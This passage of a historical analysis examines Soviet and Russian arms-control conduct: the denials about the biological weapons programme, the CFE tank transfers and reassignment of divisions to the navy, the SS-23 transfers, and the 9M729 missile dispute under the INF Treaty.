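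Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper in July. On 27 and 30 July a group of officials met in Zaikov's office to prepare the answer, which Shevardnadze was to deliver near Lake Baikal on 1 August. In the draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), he was to say that "at present" no activity in the Soviet Union breached the convention, and to add, "We have no biological weapons." He was also to offer visits to any site the Americans had named and invite American scientists to work there. The final text included the denial and a statement that the political leadership had already instructed the authorities to comply strictly.

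The drafters seem to have chosen some of these words with care. Leitenberg told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2014 that the British and Americans believed the Soviet Union had destroyed its stockpile between late 1989 and perhaps the middle of 1991. The claim to have no weapons may therefore have been becoming true, and the words "at present" avoided the past. The statement about activity was false, since Moscow later admitted that offensive work had continued until 1992. Shevardnadze alluded to the episode in his memoirs as an unpleasant story that he did not intend to tell, and added that "lying is always unproductive."

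### What Gorbachev knew before May 1990

Gorbachev knew about the programme by 15 May 1990 at the latest, when Zaikov told him in a letter that the Defence Ministry had developed biological weapons. His later denials were therefore lies, even if Zaikov had kept much from him. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when George Bush, Margaret Thatcher, their foreign ministers or other senior officials pressed Gorbachev and Shevardnadze to close the programme.

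Leitenberg also writes that the documents prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme while he was denying it. Hoffman, working from Kataev's papers, says Gorbachev's role before the letter is unclear. The two judgments are compatible because Leitenberg is writing about the denials of 1990 and 1991. It is harder to establish whether Gorbachev had known for years.

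Leitenberg found that the Politburo's papers refer to biological weapons as "Special Problems" and that discussion of them had begun by November 1986. Talks on a chemical weapons treaty were making foreign inspections likely. Officials proposed to destroy the stockpile and keep the rest of the programme, which suggests that they were more worried about inspectors than about the Biological Weapons Convention. They set a timetable of about eighteen months, but the Defence Ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, and destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

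Anyone who considered that proposal knew that the Soviet Union had biological weapons, eleven years after it had declared that it had none. Gorbachev chaired the Politburo and would normally have known about such a discussion. But as with Kataev's note on the radar, a paper prepared for the leadership is weaker evidence of what he knew than a record of who read it.

In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek says that Gorbachev approved a five-year plan for the programme. Alibek was senior enough in Biopreparat to have seen its plans, and the institute director's mention of a 1985 decree gives his claim some support. Gorbachev became general secretary in March 1985, so the decree was issued under his leadership unless it dates from the first ten weeks of that year.

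Even so, neither Alibek nor the decree shows what Gorbachev understood. He may have approved the plan without studying it, as he perhaps did with parts of the space weapons package of July 1985, and a plan for "biosecurity" would have been easier to misread than a plan for lasers. Alibek's knowledge also came from Biopreparat, whose managers did not attend top-level discussions. He is not always reliable on military matters either. Leitenberg found no evidence for the biological warheads on intercontinental missiles that Alibek described in public but apparently had not mentioned to the officials who debriefed him.

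The letter is ambiguous. If Gorbachev had followed the programme since 1985, he would hardly have needed Zaikov to explain its history to him overnight. But he was about to meet Baker and then Bush, and he may have wanted an agreed version on paper for himself and Shevardnadze. Most likely, he knew by late 1986 that the military had biological weapons and meant to get rid of the stocks, but he had not asked much about the rest of the programme. The evidence does not show that he had a full account of the research.

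Gorbachev had more information after May 1990, but the concealment continued. Aleksei Yablokov (1991), Yeltsin's adviser on ecology and health, reported to him that, according to the KGB, officials had destroyed the Sverdlovsk records under a Council of Ministers resolution of 4 December 1990. Gorbachev may not have seen that resolution, but it came from the central government, so the concealment was not limited to a few officers.

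Leitenberg attributes Gorbachev's failure to act partly to his weakness. Military officials habitually lied to him, and in the same months he was dealing with German reunification, food shortages, the independence movements in the Baltic republics and the rise of Yeltsin. He was also turning to hardliners for support. These pressures may explain why he did not take on the Defence Ministry over a programme it valued, but his denials were still dishonest. The programme survived under Gorbachev through momentum, but by 1990 he had chosen to help hide it.

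### Did Yeltsin's order end the programme?

Yeltsin had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk during the anthrax outbreak. When he took over in Moscow in January 1992, Washington pressed him to admit publicly that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, and he did. He promised the American president and the British prime minister that he would abolish it and dismiss the officials responsible. According to Leitenberg, those officials had advised him that January to continue it.

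In February Yeltsin set up a commission to oversee the closing of the programme and put General Anatoly Kuntsevich in charge, one of the men he later promised to fire. On 11 April he issued a decree that ended the programme and committed Russia to the convention. It was the clearest order any leader in Moscow had given on the subject. Yeltsin had little left to hide because he had already told the truth in public.

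Some months later Russia's Foreign Ministry gave the United Nations a declaration that named several places where the work had gone on. The Spectator (1993) reported that the ministry also claimed all offensive work had stopped on the day of the decree. The British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and the American secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, were unconvinced. On 24 August 1992 they wrote privately to the Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, that they were "very concerned" about parts of the programme.

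The Defence Ministry responded to such suspicions by contradicting President Yeltsin, who had admitted earlier that year that work on biological weapons continued after 1975. *Russia Rejects Germ Charges*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the ministry's directorate for bacteriological, radiation and chemical defence had told the newspaper Izvestia that the American accusations were "absolute lies" and that all such work had stopped in 1975. The officers would not have said this to a national newspaper if they had feared dismissal, and Yeltsin did not dismiss them.

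In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow, in which Russia agreed to open its biological sites, including military ones. According to a British minister's written answer in Hansard (1999), foreign inspectors saw only four facilities in two visits, in October 1993 and January 1994. None of the Defence Ministry's three main institutes has ever admitted a foreign inspector.

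The negotiations failed in 1996 over reciprocity, which would have let Russians inspect Western sites in return. Christopher Davis, a British intelligence officer who had helped to debrief Pasechnik, told the U.S. House of Representatives hearing that the State Department had accepted this condition at the first meeting with Soviet negotiators in London in 1990. Russian officials later asked to see American commercial and military facilities that they knew Washington would not open, and could then say that the Americans were the ones hiding something. Davis added that Bush and Thatcher had agreed to handle the matter quietly to make it easier for Moscow to comply and give up the weapons. Leitenberg also blames the Defence Ministry and the Russian negotiators for the breakdown.

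The two leading historians of the programme judge Yeltsin differently. Zilinskas writes that he tried to close it and the Defence Ministry undermined him. Leitenberg describes him as inept and uninterested, and writes that he had dropped the matter long before the talks ended, despite repeated appeals from President Clinton. Yeltsin did complain that his subordinates were stonewalling him, which supports Zilinskas's account. But he had the power to dismiss a handful of generals and had promised to do so, and he never did. Obstruction can explain why his decree failed in its first months, but it is a poor explanation for its continued failure in the following years.

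The decree had some effect, but most of the change had other causes. The Soviet military had apparently finished destroying its stockpile before Yeltsin took office. The Biopreparat and agricultural institutes needed money, and American and European programmes paid them to convert to civilian research. Foreign scientists could then visit and confirm that the work was legitimate. The military institutes made no such agreement. Leitenberg told the House hearing that the 15th Directorate had only changed its name, had at first kept all its staff, and had no doubt kept its cultures and records. He also said that, as far as he knew, the US government did not believe Russia was still producing biological weapons, though it suspected that offensive research might be continuing in secret.

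After Putin became acting president at the end of 1999, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission. Since then, according to Zilinskas, its official position has been that the Soviet programme was purely defensive and never broke the convention. The president and the Defence Ministry now agree in what they tell foreigners, as the Soviet leadership and its generals did before 1992.

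## Did the Soviet military work around treaties its leaders had signed?

The Defence Ministry overruled the Foreign Ministry on biological weapons in private, but when the two fought over tanks in 1990 and 1991, 21 other governments had copies of the figures. While Soviet diplomats were finishing the CFE Treaty, the armed forces moved thousands of weapons out of the area it would cover and listed others as naval equipment. Also in 1990, Washington learned that three Soviet allies still had SS-23 missiles, a type that Moscow had promised to destroy under the INF Treaty. Soviet officers certainly tried to protect their weapons from the CFE Treaty, but it is less certain that they acted behind Gorbachev's back, and much of what they did was legal.

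### Moving tanks beyond the Urals

The Warsaw Pact states divided their CFE quotas in Budapest on 3 November 1990, and the Soviet Union received 13,150 of the 20,000 tanks allowed to the alliance. Each country had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy or convert its surplus, under detailed rules and foreign inspection. The quotas, disposal rules and inspections did not apply east of the Urals.

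In July 1988 the Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks in the treaty area. On 18 November 1990, the day before Gorbachev signed the treaty, it declared 20,694. Over the same period its artillery there fell from 42,400 pieces to 13,828, and its armoured combat vehicles from 57,800 to 29,348. If the tanks had stayed there, the Soviet Union would have had to dispose of more than 28,000 under the treaty, instead of about 7,500.

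American officials told President Bush that between 20,000 and 40,000 items were missing from the Soviet data, according to an official US history posted online by the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet diplomats replied that since 1989 the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and sent another 8,000 to divisions in Asia or depots beyond the Urals. A later part of the history, *Over my dead body!*, reports that by January 1991 American intelligence had cut its estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 or 3,000 items, and the complaint lost its force.

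NATO governments could have known about the transfers before they signed. General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, described many of them at a Pentagon press conference in early October 1990, and Shevardnadze sent Baker detailed figures on 13 October. Before the treaty was signed, the Heritage Foundation complained in *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* that Moscow would now destroy less than half the weapons that NATO had expected. Moiseyev had not mentioned the transfers to Bush when Bush pressed him for a treaty on 2 October, according to the White House record of their talk, *Meeting with General Mikhail Moiseyev of the USSR* (1990).

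Moving the tanks was lawful avoidance, because no treaty was in force and the one under negotiation did not forbid it, but it went back on something Moscow had said. Wilcox (2020), in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, used the Kataev papers and the files of Bush's presidential library to reconstruct the dispute from both sides. He cites a report of 18 September 1990 in which Shevardnadze told Gorbachev that the continuing transfer of tanks had become one of the main obstacles to the treaty. Shevardnadze wrote that Western governments saw the transfer as a way to escape limits and inspections, and that the transfer did not fit the assurances Soviet leaders had given about eliminating the weapons they were cutting.

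Gorbachev therefore knew about the transfers two months before he signed the treaty. He also helped to cause them. In December 1988 he announced large unilateral cuts in Soviet forces, and the army had to find room for the equipment coming back from Eastern Europe. Marshal Akhromeyev, by then Gorbachev's adviser, told Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, that the European part of the country did not have enough bases for this equipment. He may well have been right, but a shortage of bases does not explain why the army kept so many of the tanks instead of scrapping them.

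A report that Gorbachev received on 17 December 1990 gives a better reason. Its signatories, who included Shevardnadze, called a reserve of combat equipment in the east "extremely necessary". The Warsaw Pact was falling apart, and they calculated that under the treaty NATO would outnumber Soviet forces by 1.4 to 1, even without counting its navies. Seven weeks later the same officials, except Shevardnadze, who had resigned, approved instructions for his successor, Bessmertnykh, for a meeting with Baker. If the Americans raised the subject, he was to say that Moscow did not intend to create a strategic reserve beyond the Urals. The drafters may have told themselves that a store of tanks for wartime mobilisation was not a strategic reserve, but Baker would hardly have seen the distinction.

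Wilcox concludes that the General Staff persuaded Gorbachev and his colleagues to mislead the Americans, and that it had also deceived Shevardnadze. Gorbachev's personal approval of the instructions can only be inferred, but he had read, or at least received, the report that they contradicted. The evidence that Shevardnadze was deceived is weaker. He knew about the transfers by September, when he complained about them. The army may have misled him about their purpose, because he wrote to Baker in October that modern tanks were re-equipping units in Asia and that the rest would go for scrap or civilian use. By 17 December he had put his name to the real explanation.

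### Army divisions in the navy

The Soviet data also showed that three motor rifle divisions, army formations with their own tanks and artillery, now belonged to the navy, which had a new branch called coastal defence. Moscow maintained that the treaty did not cover naval forces, wherever they were based. It also excluded the armoured vehicles of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the country's land-based nuclear missiles, on the grounds that they were internal security equipment. The Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), which later settled the dispute, lists the equipment at stake:

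| Force | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | none | 1,701 | none |

The naval share came to 3,738 items, far fewer than had gone east, but these were still in Europe. The other 21 signatories all rejected the Soviet position. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American legal commentary, they found no basis for it in the treaty or the negotiating record.

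Yazov came close to conceding that the treaty did not exempt the navy's equipment on land. In early December James Woolsey, the chief American negotiator, flew to Moscow to argue with him, and Yazov told him that if he had been negotiating the treaty, he would have sought a written exemption for that equipment. The negotiators knew how to write one, because they had made separate arrangements for naval aircraft based on land. Yazov still refused to change the data, and Woolsey told him that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body".

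General Bronislav Omelichev, Moiseyev's first deputy, gave a more respectable explanation. He said the army had begun transferring the three divisions in 1987, about two years before the treaty talks opened, to protect Soviet sea lanes. If so, the transfer did not start as a way round the treaty. But Wilcox notes that Soviet negotiators had several chances to claim an exemption at working level and never did. Whatever the army's original reasons, by late 1990 its commanders were using the transfer to keep weapons that everyone else at the talks had counted.

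Soviet diplomats seem to have had little to do with this. When Baker raised the naval units with Shevardnadze in Houston that December, Shevardnadze left the answer to General Ladygin of the General Staff. Woolsey, who was in the room, remembered that the explanation was tangled and that Shevardnadze sat through it "stone faced". Shevardnadze resigned a week or two later. A conservative Soviet newspaper credited the General Staff with a clever operation to repair the diplomats' errors, but the armed forces denied this.

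Shevardnadze probably knew the argument before Houston and refused to defend it, though Wilcox thinks he was apparently hearing it there for the first time. Woolsey had already quarrelled with Yazov over it in Moscow, and 21 other governments had had the Soviet data for about three weeks. Shevardnadze had also written to Gorbachev on 20 October to complain about the General Staff's preoccupation with naval forces, which he called the "alchemy" that could bring any negotiation to a dead end. Woolsey saw Shevardnadze's reaction in Houston, but he had no way of knowing what Gorbachev had told Shevardnadze.

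Scowcroft wrote that month that there was "abundant evidence" of the Defence Ministry acting largely on its own, without the Foreign Ministry's knowledge or agreement. He was probably right about the Foreign Ministry, but the defence minister could have bypassed it with Gorbachev's consent. Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation at the talks, recalled in the Federation of American Scientists' *Ambassador Grinevsky on Soviet Negotiations* that only Shevardnadze really supported the CFE Treaty. He said Gorbachev usually mediated when diplomats and officers clashed over arms control, and made sure that everyone agreed at the end. Grinevsky does not mention the naval divisions in the interview, which he gave in 1994, and he misremembers Akhromeyev as a member of the Politburo.

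Nobody has produced a document in which Gorbachev approved the reassignment before he signed the treaty, but he knew the arguments afterwards. In a memorandum to him on 4 March 1991, Yazov warned that accepting the American view would add 3,439 items to the 19,700 the Soviet Union already had to destroy, would concede that the Americans were right, and might eventually bring naval aircraft under the limits. Gorbachev left the policy in place for two more months.

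Signing the CFE Treaty changed the Soviet Union's legal position. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the Soviet Union had joined in 1986, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it enters into force. The CFE Treaty also required accurate data at signature and gave each country 90 days to correct mistakes. Moving a division to the navy in 1987 broke no agreement, but leaving its tanks out of the corrected data of February 1991 was much closer to a breach. The official US history on the Federation of American Scientists site treats the reassignment as a serious breach. The treaty's numerical limits were not yet binding, however, so strictly speaking the Soviet Union was only preparing to exceed them.

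### Moiseyev goes to Washington

Bush refused to send the treaty to the Senate while the dispute lasted. Baker told Bessmertnykh in March, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules." A letter from Bush to Gorbachev and another meeting between the foreign ministers in April changed little.

According to the memoirs of Matlock, the American ambassador, which Wilcox cites, Matlock met Gorbachev on 7 May. The Foreign Ministry had failed to bring the military into line, so Matlock suggested bypassing it by sending General Moiseyev to Washington to settle the matter. Gorbachev agreed, and within two weeks Moiseyev was there with new proposals.

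In a Jamestown Foundation account of the order that Gorbachev gave Moiseyev, the former Soviet military intelligence colonel Stanislav Lunev writes that Yazov vowed to give way only over his dead body. Woolsey had used the same words to Yazov in December, so people retelling the story may have attributed Woolsey's phrase to Yazov. Lunev also claims that Moiseyev's American counterpart advised him to hide the divisions in the Interior Ministry. Lunev cites no evidence for this conversation, and the agreement reached in June left the units with the navy.

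Under that agreement the naval forces kept their weapons, but the weapons counted towards the Soviet ceilings. To offset them, Moscow promised to reduce its other forces by 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. It could make half of the tank and artillery reductions east of the Urals, and it could convert 753 of the vehicles into a similar type that the treaty did not limit. The Strategic Rocket Forces could keep up to 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the ceilings. The naval units were exempt from routine inspections, but other countries could demand challenge inspections of them.

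The Soviet government made these promises legally binding in its statement of 14 June 1991. It also accepted a general rule that all equipment on land in the treaty area would count "irrespective of assignment", apart from the listed exceptions, so the General Staff could no longer exempt a division from the treaty by transferring it to another service.

On the same day, Moscow pledged to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 7,000 artillery pieces and 1,500 armoured combat vehicles beyond the Urals by the end of 1995, where satellites could see the results. This was only a political commitment, since the treaty gave other countries no rights beyond the Urals, but the pledge still undid part of the December plan for a reserve.

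Bush told reporters on 1 June that the two sides had reached agreement "under the original limits", according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Exchange With Reporters on Soviet-United States Relations* (1991). He sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July.

Gorbachev could apparently enforce the treaty once he decided to. Moiseyev negotiated a compromise within days of arriving in Washington, and Yazov did not prevent it, despite what he had said beforehand. But Gorbachev had good reasons to delay the order. He depended on hardliners that winter, and some of his generals already hated him for the 1988 cuts. In early 1990, General Staff contacts had told an American official that senior commanders wished they had shot Gorbachev at the airport when he came home from announcing those cuts. He seems to have let the military try its argument until it was clear that the Americans would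 give up the treaty rather than accept the military's argument.

### Who knew about the SS-23s?

The SS-23 was a mobile, nuclear-capable ballistic missile. The Soviet Union declared 200 of them when it signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 and 239 when the treaty took effect in 1988. In October 1989 it announced that it had destroyed them all. In March 1990, an East German news report mentioned SS-23s in East Germany. The United States asked for an explanation, and Soviet officials confirmed that they had sent some to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, as the Roanoke Times (1990) reported.

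The Soviet Union gave 72 SS-23 missiles to three allies, 24 to each, two years before the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). Moscow argued that it had broken no rule, because it had given the missiles away before signing and the allies were not parties to the treaty. The United States replied that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith, since both sides had understood that all SS-23s would be declared and destroyed.

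The Soviet Union had a strong argument that it had not broken the letter of the treaty. Even Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee and a harsh critic of Soviet conduct, accepted in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990) that transfers made before December 1987 technically did not violate it. He added that American intelligence had missed the missiles so completely that it probably could not confirm when they were transferred.

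Hyde's case about the spirit of the treaty is more persuasive. In 1987 Soviet negotiators objected loudly to leaving the Pershing 1A missiles of West Germany, an American ally, out of the treaty. All that time, three Soviet allies had SS-23s that Moscow did not mention. Hyde argued that when Soviet officials raised their declared total from 200 to 239, they must have deliberately left out the missiles in Eastern Europe.

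Hyde also accused Moscow of planning the transfer during the argument over the Pershings, but the dates do not fit. If the missiles left in about 1985, they went before the two sides agreed in 1987 to ban weapons of this range. Supplying allies with a new missile was normal practice in the Warsaw Pact at the time. The questionable decision came later, when somebody drew up the Soviet declaration without mentioning the 72.

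Hyde mentioned an allegation, without saying who had made it, that neither Gorbachev nor his arms negotiators had known of or approved the transfers. This is plausible for the negotiators, who depended on the General Staff for their figures and had often gone without them in the past. The officers who compiled the inventory are less likely to have been unaware, since they had to know which missiles to leave out. Gorbachev was in power by the likely date of the transfers, and supplying three governments with nuclear-capable missiles would normally have needed approval from well above a field commander. But he may have approved the deliveries in 1985 and never heard in 1987 that they had become a problem.

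By 1990 he could do little about it, because the missiles belonged to countries that were leaving Moscow's control. Germany and the Czech Republic later destroyed theirs, while Bulgaria and Slovakia were still resisting American requests in 1997. Evidence of what Moscow knew may survive among Kataev's files. Porfirenko (2007), in *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*, lists a letter on the INF Treaty from Shevardnadze to Baker, dated 28 July 1990, when Congress was demanding answers about the SS-23s. If the letter discusses those missiles, it should give Moscow's official explanation, but a letter written to reassure Baker would be weak evidence of what Soviet negotiators knew in 1987.

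## How was the 9M729 missile developed, tested and deployed?

The Soviet Union finished destroying its declared INF missiles in May 1991, and the two sides' right to inspect each other ended ten years later. After that, the United States had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to judge whether Russia was keeping the treaty. American officials concluded that Russia was violating it and eventually named the 9M729 as the missile responsible. Russia has never admitted violating the treaty, and no Russian official has released papers about the missile as Kataev did about the radar. This account therefore relies on American accusations, Russian denials, outside calculations and, since 2025, wreckage in Ukraine.

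### The ban and the test rule

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Article VII (Arms Control Association, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 1987) defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance at which it had been tested. The range of a cruise missile, which flies like a small pilotless aircraft, was the longest distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion". A cruise missile could therefore break the treaty without ever flying 500 kilometres, and an outsider who wanted to prove it needed to know the size of its fuel tank and how fast its engine burned fuel.

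The ban did not cover missiles for ships and aircraft, and Article VII(11) allowed their designers to test them on land. A cruise missile did not count as ground-launched if its owner fired it at a test site from a fixed launcher that was used only for tests and looked different from the launchers of ground-based missiles. The exemption applied only to a missile "not … to be used in a ground-based mode", so the same test was lawful for a naval missile but a violation for one that the army meant to put on a truck. Legality therefore depended partly on what the owner intended, as it did with the satellite-tracking exemption that Moscow claimed for the Krasnoyarsk radar.

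Once a launcher had fired or carried a banned missile, all launchers of that type were banned.

### Novator's related missiles

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built long-range cruise missiles for ships, aircraft and ground units, then destroyed the ground-launched version, the KS-122, under the treaty. Luzin, in *A Farewell to Arms Control*, a 2019 article on Russia's missile industry, dates Russia's return to such weapons to 1996, when Yeltsin was president and Moscow wanted an equivalent of the American Tomahawk. The main obstacle was the engine. The Soviet missiles had used one made in Ukraine, so Russian industry went back to the TRDD-50, a rival design from the late 1970s whose drawings were still in Russia.

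By the early 2000s Russia had engines that could run for the 30 or 40 minutes needed by missiles with ranges of up to 300 kilometres. A long-range missile needed an engine that could last for up to four hours, and Luzin thinks Russia could not produce one in quantity until about 2015.

The Novator design bureau worked on several cruise missiles during this period. The Kalibr, for ships and submarines, could fly about 2,000 kilometres and was legal because it was based at sea. Novator developed the 9M728, also known as the R-500, for the army, and Russian units fired it from the truck-mounted Iskander system. Russia gave the 9M728's range as 490 kilometres, just under the treaty's limit, and the United States never said that this missile broke the treaty.

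Luzin finds the 9M728 an odd weapon because Iskander already fired ballistic missiles of similar range, which fly many times faster and need neither detailed terrain maps nor a separate command vehicle. He concludes that it was an intermediate step that let engineers practise while they waited for a long-range engine. The army may simply have wanted it to help defeat missile defences. *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control*, published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI in 2018, points out that an attacker can best do this by combining ballistic and cruise missiles.

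### Two kinds of test flight

The fullest American account is a November 2018 press statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. According to Coats, Novator had probably begun covertly developing the 9M729 by the mid-2000s, started testing it late in that decade and completed the flight tests by 2015.

Coats said that Russia first flew the missile "well over 500 kilometers" from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Seen alone, the first flight could be mistaken for a lawful test of a naval missile, and the second for one of a short-range army missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance and be launched from a truck. Coats added that Russia tested permitted cruise missiles at the same site and probably expected them to provide cover.

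If the missile was the same in the fixed-launcher and mobile-launcher tests, both kinds of test broke the treaty. The exemption for fixed launchers did not apply to a missile meant for ground units. The mobile launches were illegal even if the missile flew only a short distance, because the treaty measured a cruise missile's range by how far it could fly rather than how far it flew in a test.

Russia could argue that the long flights were tests of the Kalibr and the short ones were tests of a different missile that shared many of its parts. The treaty had no procedure for telling two similar cruise missiles apart. Coats flatly rejected this explanation but did not publish the evidence that would rule it out. His judgment that Russia arranged the tests to disguise what it was testing is also an inference, though a natural one if he was right about the missile.

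Earlier American statements had been less clear. In 2015 Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that Russia had flight-tested the missile to banned ranges "as a ground-launched cruise-missile system". Most listeners would have assumed that the missile was launched from a truck on its long flights, which Coats did not allege. She may still have been legally correct, because the treaty's definition of a launcher for ground-based cruise missiles included fixed launchers.

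American press reports placed the 9M729 tests at Kapustin Yar in southern Russia. SIPRI objected that a longer-range missile fired from there would have to land in Kazakhstan, probably at the Sary Shagan range 2,000 kilometres away, and that no public information showed the 9M729 had flown there. But a cruise missile can turn in flight, so a long test could end much closer to the launch site.

### Accusation and deployment

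According to press reports summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American intelligence had noticed suspicious activity by 2008. The Obama administration began telling members of Congress in late 2011 and raised the matter with Moscow in 2013. By this account, the United States waited about five years to complain, partly because a test from a fixed launcher was not suspicious in itself.

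In July 2014 the State Department publicly determined that Russia was violating the treaty, and President Obama wrote to Putin about it. The department did not name the missile or describe the evidence, so outside experts could do little to assess the finding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014), written the next day, said the violation, "if true", was "a very serious matter".

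For more than three years, the governments argued over whether Russia knew which missile Washington meant. Russian officials said they had not received enough information to identify it. Viktor Esin, a retired general and former chief of staff of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, made the best case for this position in *A Russian View of the U.S. INF Withdrawal* (2019). He wrote that Washington refused to specify the missile for fear of exposing a source, and that Russia supplied a full record of its tests once it knew that the 9M729 was at issue.

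This is hard to believe, because by the time the State Department published its 2017 report, it had given Moscow the internal designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. With those details, the Russian government could have identified the missile by asking its own defence ministry. RFE/RL (2017) reported that Christopher Ford, a White House official, was the first to identify the 9M729 publicly, on 29 November 2017. Coats said that Moscow acknowledged the missile only after that, and immediately maintained that it was legal.

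Meanwhile, Russia had begun to deploy the missile. In October 2016 American officials reportedly believed that Russia was producing more missiles than a test programme needed. The treaty's Special Verification Commission, the forum for complaints, met that November for the first time in 13 years and achieved nothing. In December, according to press accounts, one unit moved from Kapustin Yar to an operational base. The first reports of deployment, in early 2017, described two battalions with a total of eight launchers. On 8 March General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed the deployment to Congress. By late 2018 Coats was referring to "multiple battalions".

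President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. Esin considers the accusation a pretext and thinks that Washington mainly wanted missiles to match China's, which no treaty limited. His view has some support, because John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, cited the missiles of China, Iran and North Korea when he explained the decision in Moscow. But the Obama administration had already found Russia in violation in 2014, when it wanted to keep the treaty and bring Russia back into compliance, so Trump's advisers did not invent the charge, though they may have welcomed the violation.

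Both countries suspended the treaty on 2 February 2019. It ended on 2 August, six months after the American notice of withdrawal.

### Russia's figure of 480 kilometres

At a final meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats offered to show American experts the missile if the United States would open its missile defence site in Romania. The Americans refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. Eight days later the Russian defence ministry held a public briefing outside Moscow. The United States, Britain, France and Germany stayed away, and American officials objected that a stationary display could not show how far a missile could fly.

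Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevsky, the head of Russia's Missile Troops and Artillery, said at the briefing that the 9M729 had a more powerful warhead and a more accurate control system than the 9M728, which made it heavier. According to TASS, he said the extra weight reduced the maximum range from 490 to 480 kilometres. He said the launch tube was 53 centimetres longer, but the engines and the quantity of fuel were the same.

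Matveyevsky also displayed a separate launcher, which held four missiles instead of the usual two, according to TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*. Some Western analysts had assumed that the 9M729 used the standard Iskander launcher, which would have made every launcher of that type illegal under the treaty. A separate launcher would have limited the number Russia had to destroy if it ever conceded that the missile violated the treaty.

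The Russians cited a launch during the Zapad-2017 military exercise as proof of the missile's range. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov had earlier said that a missile fired at maximum range on 18 September 2017 covered less than 480 kilometres. That flight proves very little, because the crew could have chosen a nearer target and the missile had already entered service. Esin added that the factory loaded the fuel and sealed the missile in its tube, so troops could not add more. This would prevent a unit from extending the range in the field, but it does not show how much fuel the factory loaded.

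Matveyevsky also said that every ground-to-ground missile fired at the test site between 2008 and 2014, apart from intercontinental ones, had stayed below the treaty's limit. His table of launches omitted naval missiles. If Russia had recorded the long flights as tests of a naval weapon, as the American account implies, the table would not have included them. Coats had complained two months earlier that Moscow refused to answer questions about those flights.

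Russia also accused the United States of three violations, which Esin lists:

- It used target missiles similar to banned ballistic missiles when it tested its defences.
- Its armed Predator and Reaper drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile.
- The Mk-41 launchers at its base in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as defensive interceptors.

Moscow had been making the first charge since 2000, but the treaty allowed each side to use certain booster rockets for research. The drone charge had some basis in the text, which defined a cruise missile broadly as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift. The launcher charge was the most serious. Kühn and Péczeli (2017), in *Russia, NATO, and the INF Treaty*, noted that the land version differed from the one on American warships only in electronics and software, and thought Russia might have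 a point if Washington was using a grey area in the treaty. Luzin replied that the base could not fire Tomahawks without prior tests. The United States has since built a mobile army launcher, Typhon, that incorporates a variant of the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawks. This shows that the design could be adapted, but not that anyone had done so in Romania. Even if Russia's complaint about Romania was valid, it would not have made the 9M729 legal.

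### How much fuel could it carry?

Independent analysts could not check the American account of the flights because the test data are secret. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, acknowledged this and instead estimated the missile's range from its dimensions. Nobody outside Russia knows the exact length of the 9M729, but The Insider estimated that its fuel section could hold about 407 kilograms of a dense aviation fuel.

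According to open sources, the TRDD-50 engine burns about 314 kilograms of fuel an hour at full thrust. The Insider assumed that the missile cruised at 800 kilometres an hour on 60 per cent of full thrust, burning about 188 kilograms an hour. It calculated that the fuel would last 2.16 hours, giving the missile a range of roughly 1,728 kilometres.

Several of these inputs are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for the Russian figure to be correct. Under the same assumptions, a 480-kilometre flight takes 36 minutes and uses about 113 kilograms of fuel, little more than a quarter of what the missile could hold.

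Luzin worked from Russia's description of the 9M729 as 53 centimetres longer than the 9M728. The extra length adds about 100 litres of space, which he thought was probably for fuel rather than a bigger warhead. At the rate of fuel consumption given by The Insider, 100 litres would add about 400 kilometres, so a missile that could already fly 490 kilometres would reach almost 900. That is well over the limit but far short of 1,728 kilometres. The 9M729 could go further only if it had a more efficient engine, as Luzin suggested, or if the 9M728 also had unused room for fuel. Mikhail Barabanov, a Russian military expert quoted by SIPRI, also suspected that the dispute arose from larger fuel tanks.

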